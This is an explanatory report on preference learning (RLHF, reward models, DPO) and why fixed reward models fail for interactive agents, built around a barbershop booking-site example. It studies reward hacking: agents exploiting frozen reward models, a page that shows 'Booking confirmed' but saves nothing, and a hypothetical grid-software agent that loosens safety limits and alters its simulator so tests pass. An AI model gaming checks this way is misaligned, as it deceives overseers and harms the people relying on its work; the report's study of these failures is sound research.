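# Extending human preferences from fixed comparison data to interactive and open-ended AI agent tasks

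## How human comparisons become a training signal

Preference learning methods train an AI system on human judgements of its behaviour instead of a hand-written definition of success. In the best-known method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people choose between outputs, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the system then trains to produce outputs that the second model scores highly. Developers apply RLHF or a closely related method to most large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots. Many of these models now also work as agents that edit files, run programs or search the web over many steps, receiving the result of each action before taking the next.

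The method began with tasks whose goal people can recognise but struggle to write down. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) gave the example of training a robot to scramble an egg, where nobody knows how to define a suitable reward from the robot's sensor readings. They showed people pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and asked which was better. With 900 such choices, which took less than an hour of human time, a simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used the same idea to turn the language model GPT-3 into a general assistant called InstructGPT. Human judges preferred the replies of an InstructGPT version with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of the original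 GPT-3 with 175 billion.

### Why people compare outputs instead of scoring them

An alternative to comparison is rating, where a person sees one output and scores it from 1 to 5. Each rater then has to apply the scale consistently over hundreds of items, and all raters have to use it in the same way. *Beyond User Self-Reported Likert Scale Ratings* (2020), a study of chatbot evaluation, gives this as the reason why picking the better of two dialogues is easier than rating one. *A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments* (2017) describes an image-quality project in which researchers ran eight extra experiments to bring the ratings from seven sessions onto one scale.

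Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, tested comparisons against ratings under controlled conditions. Fifteen experts, five for each of three categories of Chinese painting, judged the same 150 paintings both ways. Agreement among the experts, measured by Kendall's W on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.795 for rankings built from comparisons and 0.697 for rankings built from ratings. The gap tended to be wider on more subjective qualities such as artistic conception, which is encouraging for tasks where quality is a matter of taste. However, the comparisons gave an order without fixed units, so Zhao and colleagues needed the ratings on which experts agreed to determine where "good" begins.

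The preference a person reports also depends on how it is elicited. In *Peering Through Preferences* (2023), annotators scored replies to language-model prompts from 1 to 7, once singly and once in pairs. The single and paired scores implied inconsistent orders in 58% of 500 comparisons, probably because people attend to different qualities when they see another reply beside the one they are judging.

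Another reason to ask people for judgements of any kind is that they can often say which of two answers is better long before they could write the better one. For example, a person who cannot program can still choose between two web pages. Lambert puts this reason first in *Lecture 8*, part of a course on training language models.

### From choices to a reward model

The standard pipeline starts from a model that developers have already trained to follow instructions, using written examples of good answers. Ouyang and colleagues used about 13,000 prompts for this stage. They then sampled several replies to each of about 33,000 prompts. The replies to one prompt can differ because a language model draws each next piece of text from a probability distribution. A team of 40 contractors ranked the replies. Each ranking breaks down into pairs of a preferred and a rejected reply, and these pairs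 make up the preference dataset.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) explains that many labelling interfaces record how strongly a person prefers one reply, for instance on an eight-point scale, but developers usually reduce the answer to "chosen" and "rejected". Meta used the strength of preference to train Llama 2 but stopped doing so for Llama 3, when the benefit had shrunk. The chosen reply may also be incorrect, since the person only has to prefer it to the alternative shown.

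Next comes the reward model, which will score new outputs in place of a person. It is usually a copy of the instruction-following model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number, r. To connect these numbers with human choices, developers assume the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. For two replies A and B to the same prompt:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

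Here σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), which turns any difference into a probability between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For each pair, that means minimising the loss

−log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

Suppose the reward model gives A a score of 2 and B a score of 1. The difference is 1, and σ(1) = 1 / (1 + 0.368) = 0.73, so the model predicts that a person will choose A 73% of the time. If the person chose A, the loss is −log 0.73, or 0.31, and training widens the gap a little. If the person chose B, the loss is 1.31, and training moves the scores in the opposite direction with a gradient almost three times as large.

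Scores of 102 and 101 would have given the same 73%. Only the difference between the scores matters, much as the gap between two chess players' Elo ratings predicts who will win. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) shows more generally that two reward functions predict the same preferences if they differ by an amount that depends only on the prompt. A reward model can therefore rank replies to one request, but the comparisons do not determine whether a 2 on one request is better work than a 1 on another, or whether either is good enough.

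The formula also oversimplifies human judgement by assuming that one number can sum up each output. If people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of scores can reproduce their choices. According to Lambert, each output's score has to reflect helpfulness, honesty, tone, length and taste, along with the annotator's culture and the design of the labelling screen. The formula also implies that people almost never err when the gap between scores is large, which is untrue of tired contractors. Christiano and colleagues corrected for this by assuming that one answer in ten is random. Developers keep the Bradley–Terry model because it is easy to fit and works well enough in practice.

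### Training the policy against the scores

The model in training is the policy, a rule that assigns probabilities to possible outputs. In the last stage of the pipeline the policy writes replies to fresh prompts, about 31,000 of them for InstructGPT, with no human labels. The reward model scores each reply, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm shifts the policy's probabilities towards replies that score well. The quantity it maximises, on average over prompts x and replies y, is

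r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) )

where π(y|x) is the probability that the policy gives the reply and π₀(y|x) is the probability that the starting model gives it. The average of the logarithm is the KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy has moved from its starting point, and β sets the price of moving. With β at 0.1, a reply that the policy has made ten times as likely as before pays a penalty of 0.1 × log 10, or 0.23. If the reply scores half a point above its rivals, the move is worth making. If it scores a tenth of a point above them, it is not.

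Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and it stops the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers. In giving the first reason, they acknowledge that the reward model is a proxy for human preferences, fitted to the outputs of an earlier policy, and may fail once the policy writes differently.

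The pipeline worked well by the measure its designers chose. Judges preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 about 85% of the time, and people who had not labelled any of the training data favoured it about as often as those who had. Ouyang and colleagues caution that these preferences are mostly those of their labellers and researchers, not any broader notion of "human values".

### Training on the pairs directly

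Fitting a reward model and then running reinforcement learning against it is expensive and often unstable. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, reaches the same mathematical goal with neither. It rests on a known result: for any reward r, the policy that best trades reward against the KL penalty is

π*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is a sum over every possible reply, and it makes the probabilities add up to one. Nobody can compute it in practice. But the equation also runs backwards and expresses the reward in terms of the policy:

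r(x, y) = β log( π*(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ) + β log Z(x)

The Bradley–Terry formula needs only the difference between the rewards of two replies to the same prompt, and there Z(x) cancels. What remains is a loss that contains nothing but the policy, the starting model and the recorded pairs:

−log σ( β log( π(chosen)/π₀(chosen) ) − β log( π(rejected)/π₀(rejected) ) )

In effect, the policy acts as its own reward model. Its implied score for a reply is β times the logarithm of the factor by which the reply's probability has changed since training began. With β = 0.1 again, if training has doubled the probability of the chosen reply and halved that of the rejected one, the implied scores differ by 0.14. The predicted probability that the chosen reply is preferred is then only 53%, so training continues to widen the gap. Pairs that the policy still ranks incorrectly get the largest updates.

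Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on models of up to 6 billion parameters and found it as good as or better than the standard pipeline at controlling sentiment, summarising and answering single messages. Lambert reports that later comparisons have put it slightly behind reinforcement learning, and he gives two probable causes. The loss rewards only a wider gap between the two replies, so both can become less probable while text that appears nowhere in the dataset becomes more probable. The pairs also come from older or different models, so the policy learns nothing about the replies it would write itself. DPO remains popular because it is simple and takes little compute, and the choice of data often matters more than the choice of algorithm.

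### Rewards that a program can check

For some tasks, a program can score the output by comparing a mathematical answer with the known solution, or by running code against unit tests, which are small programs that each check one expected behaviour. Training on such a verifiable reward uses the check instead of a reward model. Tülu 3, an openly documented training recipe from 2024, gave the approach its name. It applied the checks to about 10,000 prompts, after a preference stage with about a million comparison pairs. The Chinese company DeepSeek then scaled up the approach for its R1 model, and finished with a stage that mixed checked problems with ordinary preference-based reward models. Recipes from 2026 use far more reinforcement learning. Several train specialist models for different domains and then distil them into one, a shift that Lambert links to the rise of coding agents.

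Checks have not replaced human preferences because they cover only what someone can write a check for. A unit test can establish that a form saves its data, but a person still has to judge whether a customer will find the form confusing.

### Offline, online, interactive, open-ended

Discussions of agents often confuse the terms offline, online and on-policy. Offline and online refer to when people make the judgements. In offline preference learning, people make all the comparisons before training begins, as in the original form of DPO. In online preference learning, they make new comparisons as the policy changes, so they judge its current behaviour. Christiano and colleagues collected comparisons this way throughout training. On-policy data strictly means data from the current version of the policy, but with preference data people use the term more loosely for outputs from a recent model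 of the same family.

Interactive and open-ended refer to the task. A task is interactive if the agent acts, observes what happened and acts again, so that its own choices shape what it faces next. A task is open-ended if many results would be acceptable and no mechanical check can measure their quality. Either property can occur without the other:

| | A mechanical check exists | Open-ended |
|---|---|---|
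| **One reply** | Solve an equation | Write a short poem |
| **Interactive** | Repair a program until its tests pass | Design a website with a client |

The timing of judgements doesn't depend on whether a task is interactive or open-ended. A developer can gather fresh comparisons of poems every week, or train an interactive agent on a two-year-old dataset.

### A booking website, and what chat ratings say about it

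The rest of this report uses one example. The owner of a small barbershop asks a coding agent for "a page where customers can book a haircut". The agent chooses a database, writes the files, runs them and shows a preview. The owner replies that customers should be able to pick their barber. Two previews later, the owner asks the agent to remove user accounts because people will give up. The work is interactive, and most of it is open-ended. A test can confirm that two customers cannot book the same barber at the same hour, but no test covers whether the page looks trustworthy or whether the agent should have asked about accounts before building them.

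Even if the developer of this agent has only a large dataset of rated chat replies, that data is of some use. Of the prompts behind InstructGPT's reward model, 46% were requests for writing, 12% were open questions and 11% were requests for ideas. Comparisons on such prompts can teach the agent to explain itself clearly, follow explicit constraints and keep its messages to a sensible length. Some of this carries over to unfamiliar tasks. Ouyang and colleagues saw InstructGPT answer questions about code and follow instructions in languages other than English, both very rare in its training data, though they tested this only informally.

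The gaps come from how the data is structured. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action changes the state of the world, and the next decision starts from that new state. In standard RLHF, as Lambert describes it, one prompt and one reply make up the whole episode, the reply does not affect the next prompt, and a single score covers the episode. No pair in such a dataset shows how a poor choice of database in the third step makes the owner's request in the fortieth step take much more work. A judge who sees one reply cannot see the hour of wasted work that a short question would have prevented. Conversations with several turns only partly help, since people normally judge only the last reply and the earlier turns are fixed. These comparisons can show which answer best takes up the remark about accounts, but not whether the agent will still respect that remark ten files later.

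The judgements also come from contractors who have never met the barber's customers. Because the scores are only relative, they can rank one version of the site above another without showing the agent that the site is finished.

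## Why a reward model fitted once fails as the agent changes

A reward model is most accurate on behaviour similar to what people judged for its training data. Reinforcement learning then moves the policy away from that behaviour and towards whatever scores highest, including outputs the reward model overrates. Errors too rare to matter in the original data can then determine most of the agent's behaviour.

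This failure is a case of distribution shift, a difference between the inputs a model learned from and the inputs it receives later. For an agent, the shift can come from new behaviour on the same task, from new tasks, or from longer interaction. When barbers ask for booking pages, the trained agent may build pages unlike any that annotators compared. A barber may also ask the agent to rescue ten years of appointments from an old spreadsheet, a task on which annotators have never compared two attempts. In a long interaction, early actions also change later situations, so one poor choice, such as the wrong database, may leave the agent working for the rest of the job in a project that a better agent would never have produced.

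### Fitting the reward model while the agent trains

In their 2017 experiments, Christiano and colleagues dealt with new behaviour by continuing to train the reward model as the policy changed. Three processes ran at the same time, each passing its results to the next without waiting for it. In the first, the policy acted in a game or simulator and trained on the predicted rewards. In the second, the system picked pairs of clips from the policy's behaviour and sent them to a person to compare. In the third, the reward model trained on all the comparisons collected so far.

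The reward model gave a reward r to every time step, and a clip's score was the sum over its steps:

P(A preferred to B) = σ( Σ r over the steps of A − Σ r over the steps of B )

People judged each clip as a whole, but fitting this formula to many overlapping situations spread the credit over individual moments, so the policy received a reward at every step.

People compared clips most often at the start of training, and the rate roughly halved each time the number of training steps doubled. This schedule gave the policy a usable reward early and saved some labels for situations that only a better policy would reach. To choose the pairs, Christiano and colleagues trained three reward models on different samples of the data and asked people to compare the clips on which the models disagreed most. This method helped less than one might expect, and on some tasks it did worse than choosing pairs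 at random.

On eight simulated robot tasks, 700 human comparisons per task produced agents nearly as good as those trained on the true reward. On seven Atari video games, agents trained with 5,500 human comparisons per game improved substantially in most cases, but the Q*bert agent never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. On Enduro, a driving game, people tended to favour any progress towards overtaking, and the agent trained on their choices beat a standard one trained on the real score. Contractors averaged three to five seconds per query, and each experiment took 30 minutes to five hours of their time. The human-feedback results come from a single run per task.

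Clip length mattered too. On the robot tasks, matching these results with single frames would have taken many more comparisons. Longer clips gave the reward model more information per clip but less per frame. With very short clips, people spent most of their time working out what was happening. Beyond a certain length, the time they needed grew in proportion to the length of the clip, and Christiano and colleagues chose roughly the shortest clip for which this held.

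Christiano and colleagues then removed parts of the method one at a time. In one test, they collected all the comparisons at the beginning of training, so the reward model learned from a fixed dataset. A program made the choices using the true score, so human error played no part. The agents did poorly. On Pong, a simple table-tennis game, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and it played extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence. The researchers explain that the reward model had captured only part of the true reward. An untrained player loses most of its points, so the early clips probably contained many examples of losing a point and few of winning one.

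### A frozen reward model in Atari games

The reward model in the Pong result may have failed only because its early data was too poor. One trained on an agent's behavior all the way to skilled play might be safe to freeze. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) tested this on nine Atari games in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*. Their agents first imitated recordings of an expert player and then trained on a reward model. The annotator compared up to 6,800 pairs of clips per game, with each clip lasting about 1.7 seconds. The first 500 pairs were compared before the main training and the rest during it. In most experiments, the annotator was again a program.

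For each game, the researchers took the reward model from the most successful run, stopped updating it, and trained a new agent against it from scratch. The new agent did not do significantly better in any game than agents whose reward model had trained alongside them, even though a finished reward model ought to make learning easier. It did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. In those three games, the predicted reward rose dramatically during training while the game score collapsed, so a developer who watched only the predicted reward would have thought training was going very well.

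The frozen reward models had learned from clips of both weak and strong play, but those clips came from one agent's training. A new agent could behave differently as it learned and find errors in the reward model that the first agent never encountered. Ibarz and colleagues found persistent exploitation only when the reward model was frozen. With continuing feedback, an exploit soon appeared in the clips, the annotator marked it down, and the score recovered. Temporary drops still occurred, particularly when the labels contained errors.

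The same experiments show a coverage problem unrelated to freezing. Without the expert recordings, agents made no progress on Montezuma's Revenge or Private Eye, however many comparisons they received. These games require a long series of correct moves before anything good happens. The agents never reached the situations that mattered, so the annotator could not judge them.

### Judging what the agent has never done

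*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) concludes more generally that a reward model has to be accurate on states the agent has never visited, because the agent will explore a promising approach only if the reward model gives it a high score in advance, and will avoid a harmful one only if the model gives it a low score before the agent has tried it.

Neural networks extrapolate poorly. Most are built from piecewise linear units, so their output continues in a straight line when an input lies far outside the training data. Leike and colleagues point out that the predicted reward then goes towards plus or minus infinity for extreme inputs. If annotators slightly preferred pages with a reassuring confirmation message, a reward model could keep adding reward for each additional message.

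They also consider this shift more serious for the reward model than for the policy. A policy that fails in new surroundings can sometimes recover through further training if the reward model still works there. When the reward model is wrong, further training makes the behaviour worse.

Online feedback helps because people judge the agent's current behavior and can correct an exploit when they see it. But this feedback comes only after an outcome, so although it can improve the reward model, it can't undo harm already done. That is acceptable in a video game, where the worst result is a restart, but not for a personal assistant that might send a disastrous email or a coding agent that might delete a barber's only copy of next month's appointments.

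Leike and colleagues suggested asking people to judge hypothetical situations, perhaps described in words, and having agents predict the results of a plan so that the reward model can score it before the agent acts. But a model that generates the hypothetical situations may itself fail on unfamiliar inputs. The researchers knew of no principled solution, so they proposed either widening the training data to include all relevant cases or detecting unfamiliar inputs and handing those decisions to a person. However, they judged the uncertainty estimates of the time too poor to detect such inputs reliably.

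They also suggested that an agent that has learned broad concepts such as fairness or cooperation might need much less feedback, because the reward model could build on those concepts instead of learning them from nothing. Language models have a great deal of this background, which the Atari networks lacked. InstructGPT's informal successes with code and foreign languages fit this expectation. The Atari failures therefore show how the problem arises, but they are weak evidence of how often it arises in a modern agent.

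### A reward model that is right 99.9% of the time

A reward model can be accurate on sampled behaviour and still fail as the agent changes. Suppose that an agent, asked for a booking page, produces one of 1,000 possible pages with equal probability. Of these, 999 work adequately, and the owner would give each of them 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, as does the reward model. The last page displays "Booking confirmed" in an elegant design but saves nothing. The owner would give it 0, but the reward model gives it 1 because it scores only the appearance of the screen.

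On pages sampled from this agent, the reward model is right 99.9% of the time. A test set of 500 such pages has a 61% chance of not including the faulty page, and the measured accuracy is then 100%. But a policy that maximises the score will choose the faulty page every time.

A KL penalty softens this result. The previous section's formula for the best policy under such a penalty gives these figures for the 1,000 pages:

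| Strength of the penalty | Share of faulty pages | Average predicted score | Average value to the owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.1% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| β = 0.2 | 1.2% | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| β = 0.1 | 12.9% | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| β = 0.05 | 95.7% | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| No penalty | 100% | 1.00 | 0.00 |

The predicted score rises in every row while the value to the owner falls. Between β = 0.1 and β = 0.05, the agent goes from mostly sound to almost always broken, so developers have to choose β carefully (a later section covers how).

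Training can only reinforce a flaw that appears in the policy's replies during training. If the policy writes one reply to each of 31,000 prompts, the number used in InstructGPT's last stage, a flaw with a one-in-a-thousand chance of appearing in each reply will appear about 31 times, which is often enough to be reinforced. A one-in-a-billion flaw would probably never appear unless training on something else first made it more likely.

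### Why test error does not limit the damage

The example is an instance of a general result. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, consider a finite set of possible states, each of which people value somewhere between 0 and 1. The agent optimises a proxy, a second set of values that may differ from the human ones on at most a fraction β of the states (this β is unrelated to the KL penalty). They call a proxy catastrophic if optimising it ever harder drives the human value to its lowest possible level. When people rate no state as perfect, a catastrophic proxy exists exactly when

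β ≥ 1 / (number of states)

Optimising a proxy instead of the real objective can lose a lot of value, called regret, even if the proxy is wrong about only one state. The proof shows this by giving the worst state the top score, as the faulty page did. A bound on average error therefore puts no useful limit on regret.

Tasks with many excellent results are somewhat safer. If people rate m states as perfect, a proxy must misjudge at least m + 1 states before the worst outcome is certain, because any perfect state that keeps its top score remains a possible choice. With 100 perfect pages among 1,000, that means 101 errors. This helps open-ended work, but it depends on the scale having a maximum score, so that a faulty page can at best tie with the perfect ones. An ordinary reward model's scores have no maximum, so one faulty page can outscore all the perfect ones.

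For continuous worlds, Cross and colleagues prove that a catastrophic proxy exists however strict the test is. They construct it by adding a spike to the human values at the worst point, thin enough that random testing almost always misses it. They don't claim that training is likely to produce such proxies, and they expect most natural proxies that pass a strict test to be well aligned. Estimating the risk would require knowing which reward functions training tends to find. In experiments by Ibarz and colleagues, frozen reward models failed badly in three of nine games, which gives a rough indication of the risk for one kind of network.

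A proxy can also go wrong without any spike. Cross and colleagues describe a restaurant agent that correctly values both the number of meals and customer satisfaction, but trades one off against the other at the wrong rate. The agent always reaches an outcome where neither quantity could increase without reducing the other. Of those outcomes, it may still pick the one its owner likes least, with a great many meals and no satisfied customers. For the barber, the equivalent would be a form that collects every useful detail about a customer but takes ten minutes to fill in.

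Errors of this systematic kind do more harm than random ones, because optimisation pushes towards them consistently. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) models them by splitting the reward into a true part q, the chance that an output is acceptable, and a spurious part s, a feature that happened to go with acceptable outputs in the preference data:

r = αq + (1 − α)s

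Suppose α = 0.8, so most of the reward is sound, and one page is 0.1 less acceptable than another but has the spurious feature in full, while the other lacks it. The worse page loses 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 and gains 0.2 from the spurious feature, so its reward is 0.12 higher. With a KL penalty of 0.05, training multiplies the odds of choosing the worse page by exp(0.12/0.05), or about 11.

### Separating the sources of error

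The results of Cross and colleagues concern the worst case under unlimited optimisation. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, bound the error for a particular policy that has moved a particular distance. After training, a developer measures the predicted reward minus a KL penalty on a sample of replies. They show that the gap between this objective and the same objective computed with the true reward is at most the sum of three terms.

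The sampling error arises because the developer measures a finite number of prompts and replies. The KL-clipping error arises from how developers estimate the KL penalty. They use sampled replies, a few of which give extreme probability ratios that destabilise training, so they clip the logarithm of the ratio at a threshold τ. This changes the objective slightly, and more data does not remove the difference.

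The reward-shift error is the one that matters most here. Tang and colleagues show that it is at most

C × √L

where L is the reward model's mean squared error on the distribution that produced its training data, and C is a coverage coefficient. To compute C, take the ratio of each output's new probability to its old one, square it, average the squares over the old distribution, and take the square root. If the policy has not moved, C is 1.

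In the booking example, the reward model has an error of 1 on one page in 1,000, so L = 0.001 and √L = 0.032. A policy that always picks the faulty page makes it 1,000 times as likely, so C = √(0.001 × 1,000²) = √1,000 = 31.6. The bound C√L is then 1, which is both the actual error and the largest possible on this scale. At β = 0.1, where the policy picks the faulty page 12.9% of the time, C is 4.2 and the bound is 0.13, close to the actual error of 0.129.

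Sampling error is small by comparison. With 31,000 prompts, one reply to each, a KL penalty of 0.1 and a threshold of 5, it is at most 0.034 with 95% confidence. So a developer can measure the predicted score very precisely and still know little about the real quality of the work. Beyond a certain point, money for more evaluation prompts would be better spent on comparisons of the new policy's own behaviour, which reduce C.

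Tang and colleagues also split C into a factor for new prompts and a factor for new behaviour, and show that C is at most their product. Suppose 1% of the labelled prompts were requests to build software and the deployed agent receives only such requests. The prompt factor is then √(0.01 × 100²) = 10, even before the policy changes. If training also contributes a behaviour factor of 4.2, the guarantee is 42 times weaker than on the original data. A strong KL penalty reduces only the behaviour factor, so reducing the prompt factor requires data on the new tasks.

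The bound has practical limits. Nobody can observe L directly, because pairwise choices do not reveal the true reward. If the new policy does something that the old data could never have contained, C is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing. A large C means that the reward model's errors might fall on exactly the behaviour the new policy produces, but it does not prove that anything has gone wrong. Optimisation makes this overlap more likely than it would be by chance.

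### How longer interaction makes the problem worse

Tang and colleagues analyse single prompts and single replies. One can extend their coefficient, C, to a long task by treating the whole trajectory as one long reply, but C then grows quickly. The probability of a trajectory is the product of the probabilities of its steps, so small changes multiply. Suppose training changes the policy only slightly, so that the average squared ratio at each step is 1.1, and the steps are independent. C is then 1.05 for one step, 6.7 for 40 steps and nearly 14,000 for 200 steps. Real steps are not independent, and a reward model does not need to have seen an exact trajectory to judge it sensibly. Still, a policy that looks almost unchanged at every step can produce whole projects unlike any in the data.

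A reward model can also fail on long tasks without any distribution shift. When people compare parts of a trajectory, they may judge a step by where it leads rather than by its own worth. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) illustrates this with an agent that moves among three states: a neutral state worth 0 per step, an unpleasant state worth −1, and a prize state. The agent can reach the prize only through the unpleasant state, and it returns to the neutral state afterward. If the prize is worth 10 and the agent has at best a one-in-ten chance per step of moving from the neutral state to the unpleasant one, the best policy earns an average of 0.75 per step.

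People who think ahead will prefer the unpleasant state to the neutral one, because the prize comes next. A reward model that fits these choices as well as possible therefore gives the unpleasant state a high reward of its own. The policy that maximises the learned reward stays in that state forever and loses 1 per step. More comparisons of the same kind would not help, since the reward model already fits them. A coding agent could fail in a similar way if annotators preferred clips in which it wrote careful plans, because those plans lead to good websites. The agent would learn that planning itself is rewarded.

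### Fixed objectives and very large sets of outcomes

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) estimate how much information a fixed reward model would need to be safe for a highly capable agent, and conclude that the amount is impractically large. In their setting, a designer supplies a proxy reward before the agent learns anything about its environment. The agent then learns how the environment behaves and chooses the policy that maximises the proxy.

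They define catastrophe by comparison with two kinds of ignorance. An agent that acts at random, with no knowledge of its surroundings, is useless but mostly harmless. An agent that competently maximises an arbitrary reward is much worse, because it rearranges the world for no good reason. Marklund and colleagues call a result catastrophic if its true value falls below a safety threshold that lies between these two levels. To stay above the threshold, the proxy must contain at least this many bits of information about the true reward:

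(1 / p) × D(v, u)

Here v is the threshold, and u is approximately the value that comes from maximising an arbitrary reward. D is the KL divergence between two coins that land heads with probabilities v and u. The attainability p is the chance that a capable agent could bring about an outcome if it tried, for the outcome where that chance is highest. When p is tiny, any single good outcome will probably be impossible, so the proxy has to specify about 1/p of them.

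The number of bits the proxy needs depends heavily on p. With v = 0.5 and u = 0.01, D is 2.3 bits, so if p is one in a million, the proxy needs 2.3 million bits. Ibarz and colleagues estimate that human comparisons yield a few hundred bits per hour. At 300 bits per hour, 2.3 million bits would take about 7,700 hours. If p is one in a billion, the proxy needs 2.3 billion bits, which would take almost eight million hours. Marklund and colleagues suggest that a coding agent might need millions or billions of alternatives, and they allow terabytes of information for each one, which makes the total far larger.

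Marklund and colleagues' main example is a coding agent that maintains an energy grid's software. Its reward depends on the number of power cuts and whether the code passes simulated tests. Most power cuts are protective shutdowns that occur when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit, so the agent loosens the limits, then alters the simulator to keep the tests passing. The scenario is hypothetical, but they liken it to reports of agents that modify unit tests to improve their results.

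The least realistic assumption for real agents is that the rewards of different outcomes are statistically independent, so learning the value of one outcome gives no information about any other. Real reward models generalise. Someone who has judged one booking page that loses appointments has in effect judged thousands of others that do the same. Marklund and colleagues recognise this and extend the theorem to groups of outcomes, with perfect generalisation within a group and none between groups. They argue that the requirement stays just as large, but their argument assumes that the outcomes in a group are either all attainable or all unattainable. That seems wrong for broad groups. No agent can guarantee one exact sequence of logs and customer messages, but a good agent can almost always deliver some working booking page. For a group that broad, p is close to 1 and the formula requires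 only a few bits.

The formula also counts information from every source, including the human writing a language model is pretrained on. A modern reward model starts with far more information about human preferences than its comparisons supply, so counting only the comparisons overstates the shortfall.

Real agents are not perfect maximisers either. Developers penalise movement away from a starting model, stop training early and deploy the result with fixed parameters. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that such a system does not explicitly optimise any objective once deployed, but leave open whether it may behave as though it did. They also prove that weak optimisation can help. Under a mild condition, however little information a designer can convey, some proxy optimised at some level of pressure does better than acting in ignorance. The danger appears as the pressure increases, as it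 did in the table of booking pages. The theorem is therefore more relevant to agents much stronger than their reward models than to a lightly trained assistant.

The assumption that the objective is fixed in advance holds best. It accurately describes offline preference learning and the frozen reward models in Atari. Marklund and colleagues name learning preferences online as a possible alternative. The designer can then react to what the agent does, the agent can ask about outcomes it is unsure of, and the environment may contain evidence of what people want. The barber's remark that customers will give up if they have to create an account is such evidence, and no one could have put it in the dataset beforehand.

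## Choosing what people compare in a long task

New comparisons can correct a reward model only if the judge sees enough of the agent's work to tell good behaviour from bad. When an agent takes 40 steps to build a booking website, the developer has to choose how much of that work to show the judge. The judge could compare two possible next actions, two segments of several steps each, two whole trajectories, or two finished websites.

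### Actions, segments, trajectories and results

| Unit | What the judge sees | Cost | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| **One action** | The job so far and two possible next steps, such as asking about user accounts or building them | Seconds per choice, but 40 choices per job | How the owner would react, and how the rest of the job would go |
| **Segment** | A stretch of work, such as building the calendar | Minutes, plus time to understand the context | Whether the calendar suits what comes later |
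| **Whole trajectory** | Every message, command and preview | Perhaps an hour from someone who can read code | Which steps made the difference |
| **Finished result** | Two working websites | A few minutes of clicking | Wasted work, risky commands, and faults that appear only later |

Single actions give the most precise signal, but people often cannot judge them. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (Lang, Calandriello and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a chatbot that can either answer a question directly or ask for more details. A direct answer is usually better, but not when the chatbot knows too little to answer well. A rater can't tell which case applies without seeing what the user says next and how the chatbot uses it. A rater who sees only the next step of the barber's job has the same difficulty judging a question about accounts.

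Segments show some of the consequences, but someone has to decide where to cut. Christiano and colleagues used roughly the shortest clips that people could follow. Boundaries are less natural in a coding job than in a video game, and a segment that ends just after the agent deletes a table looks terrible even if the next step would have rebuilt it. In *Solving the Granularity Mismatch*, Gao, Sun and colleagues (2025) tried four ways of cutting: a fixed number of pieces, pieces of fixed length, a cut wherever the policy becomes uncertain about its next action, and a language model that divides the transcript into sub-tasks. They expected the last to give the most meaningful pieces. In their example, a household agent fetches an apple by walking to the fridge, opening it and taking the apple, and none of these actions has much value without the others.

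Whole trajectories leave nothing out, but few people can read 40 steps of programming carefully, and the barber can't. The barber can easily compare two finished websites. But two equally good websites may come from one agent that worked on a copy of the appointment list and another that experimented on the only original. A developer who collects only the barber's verdicts will reward both agents equally. It therefore makes sense to ask the barber about results and programmers about selected segments.

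### Two models of what a choice means

Comparisons of segments are also harder to interpret than comparisons of results. Christiano and colleagues' formula, which most later work adopted, assumes that people tend to prefer the segment with the higher partial return, which is the sum of the rewards in that segment.

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people instead prefer the segment that is closer to the best possible behaviour. Let V*(s) be the highest total reward that an agent could still collect from situation s. If actions have predictable results, a segment's regret is

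regret = V*(start) − (rewards in the segment + V*(end))

and the chance that a person prefers segment A to segment B is

P(A preferred to B) = σ( regret(B) − regret(A) )

Suppose an agent receives a reward of −1 for every step until it reaches a goal five steps away, so V*(start) is −5. In segment A it takes two steps towards the goal, and in segment B it takes two steps away from it.

| | Rewards in the segment | Steps still needed | V*(end) | Regret |
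|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A: towards the goal** | −2 | 3 | −3 | −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0 |
| **B: away from the goal** | −2 | 7 | −7 | −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4 |

The partial returns are equal, so the first model predicts that people will choose A 50% of the time. The regret model predicts σ(4), or about 98%, which is much closer to what we would expect from a sensible judge.

The two models can also predict opposite choices. Knox and colleagues describe one car that speeds towards a brick wall but hasn't yet hit it, and another that escapes a crash with a scrape. The first car has the higher partial return, because the only penalty so far is for the scrape. A coding agent might quickly add features to an unsuitable database, like the first car, or spend ten dull steps moving to a better one, like the second.

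When results depend on luck, the regret model scores each action by its average result rather than its actual one. If an agent alters the barber's live appointment list without a backup and happens to lose nothing, that segment still has high regret, even though its partial return looks fine.

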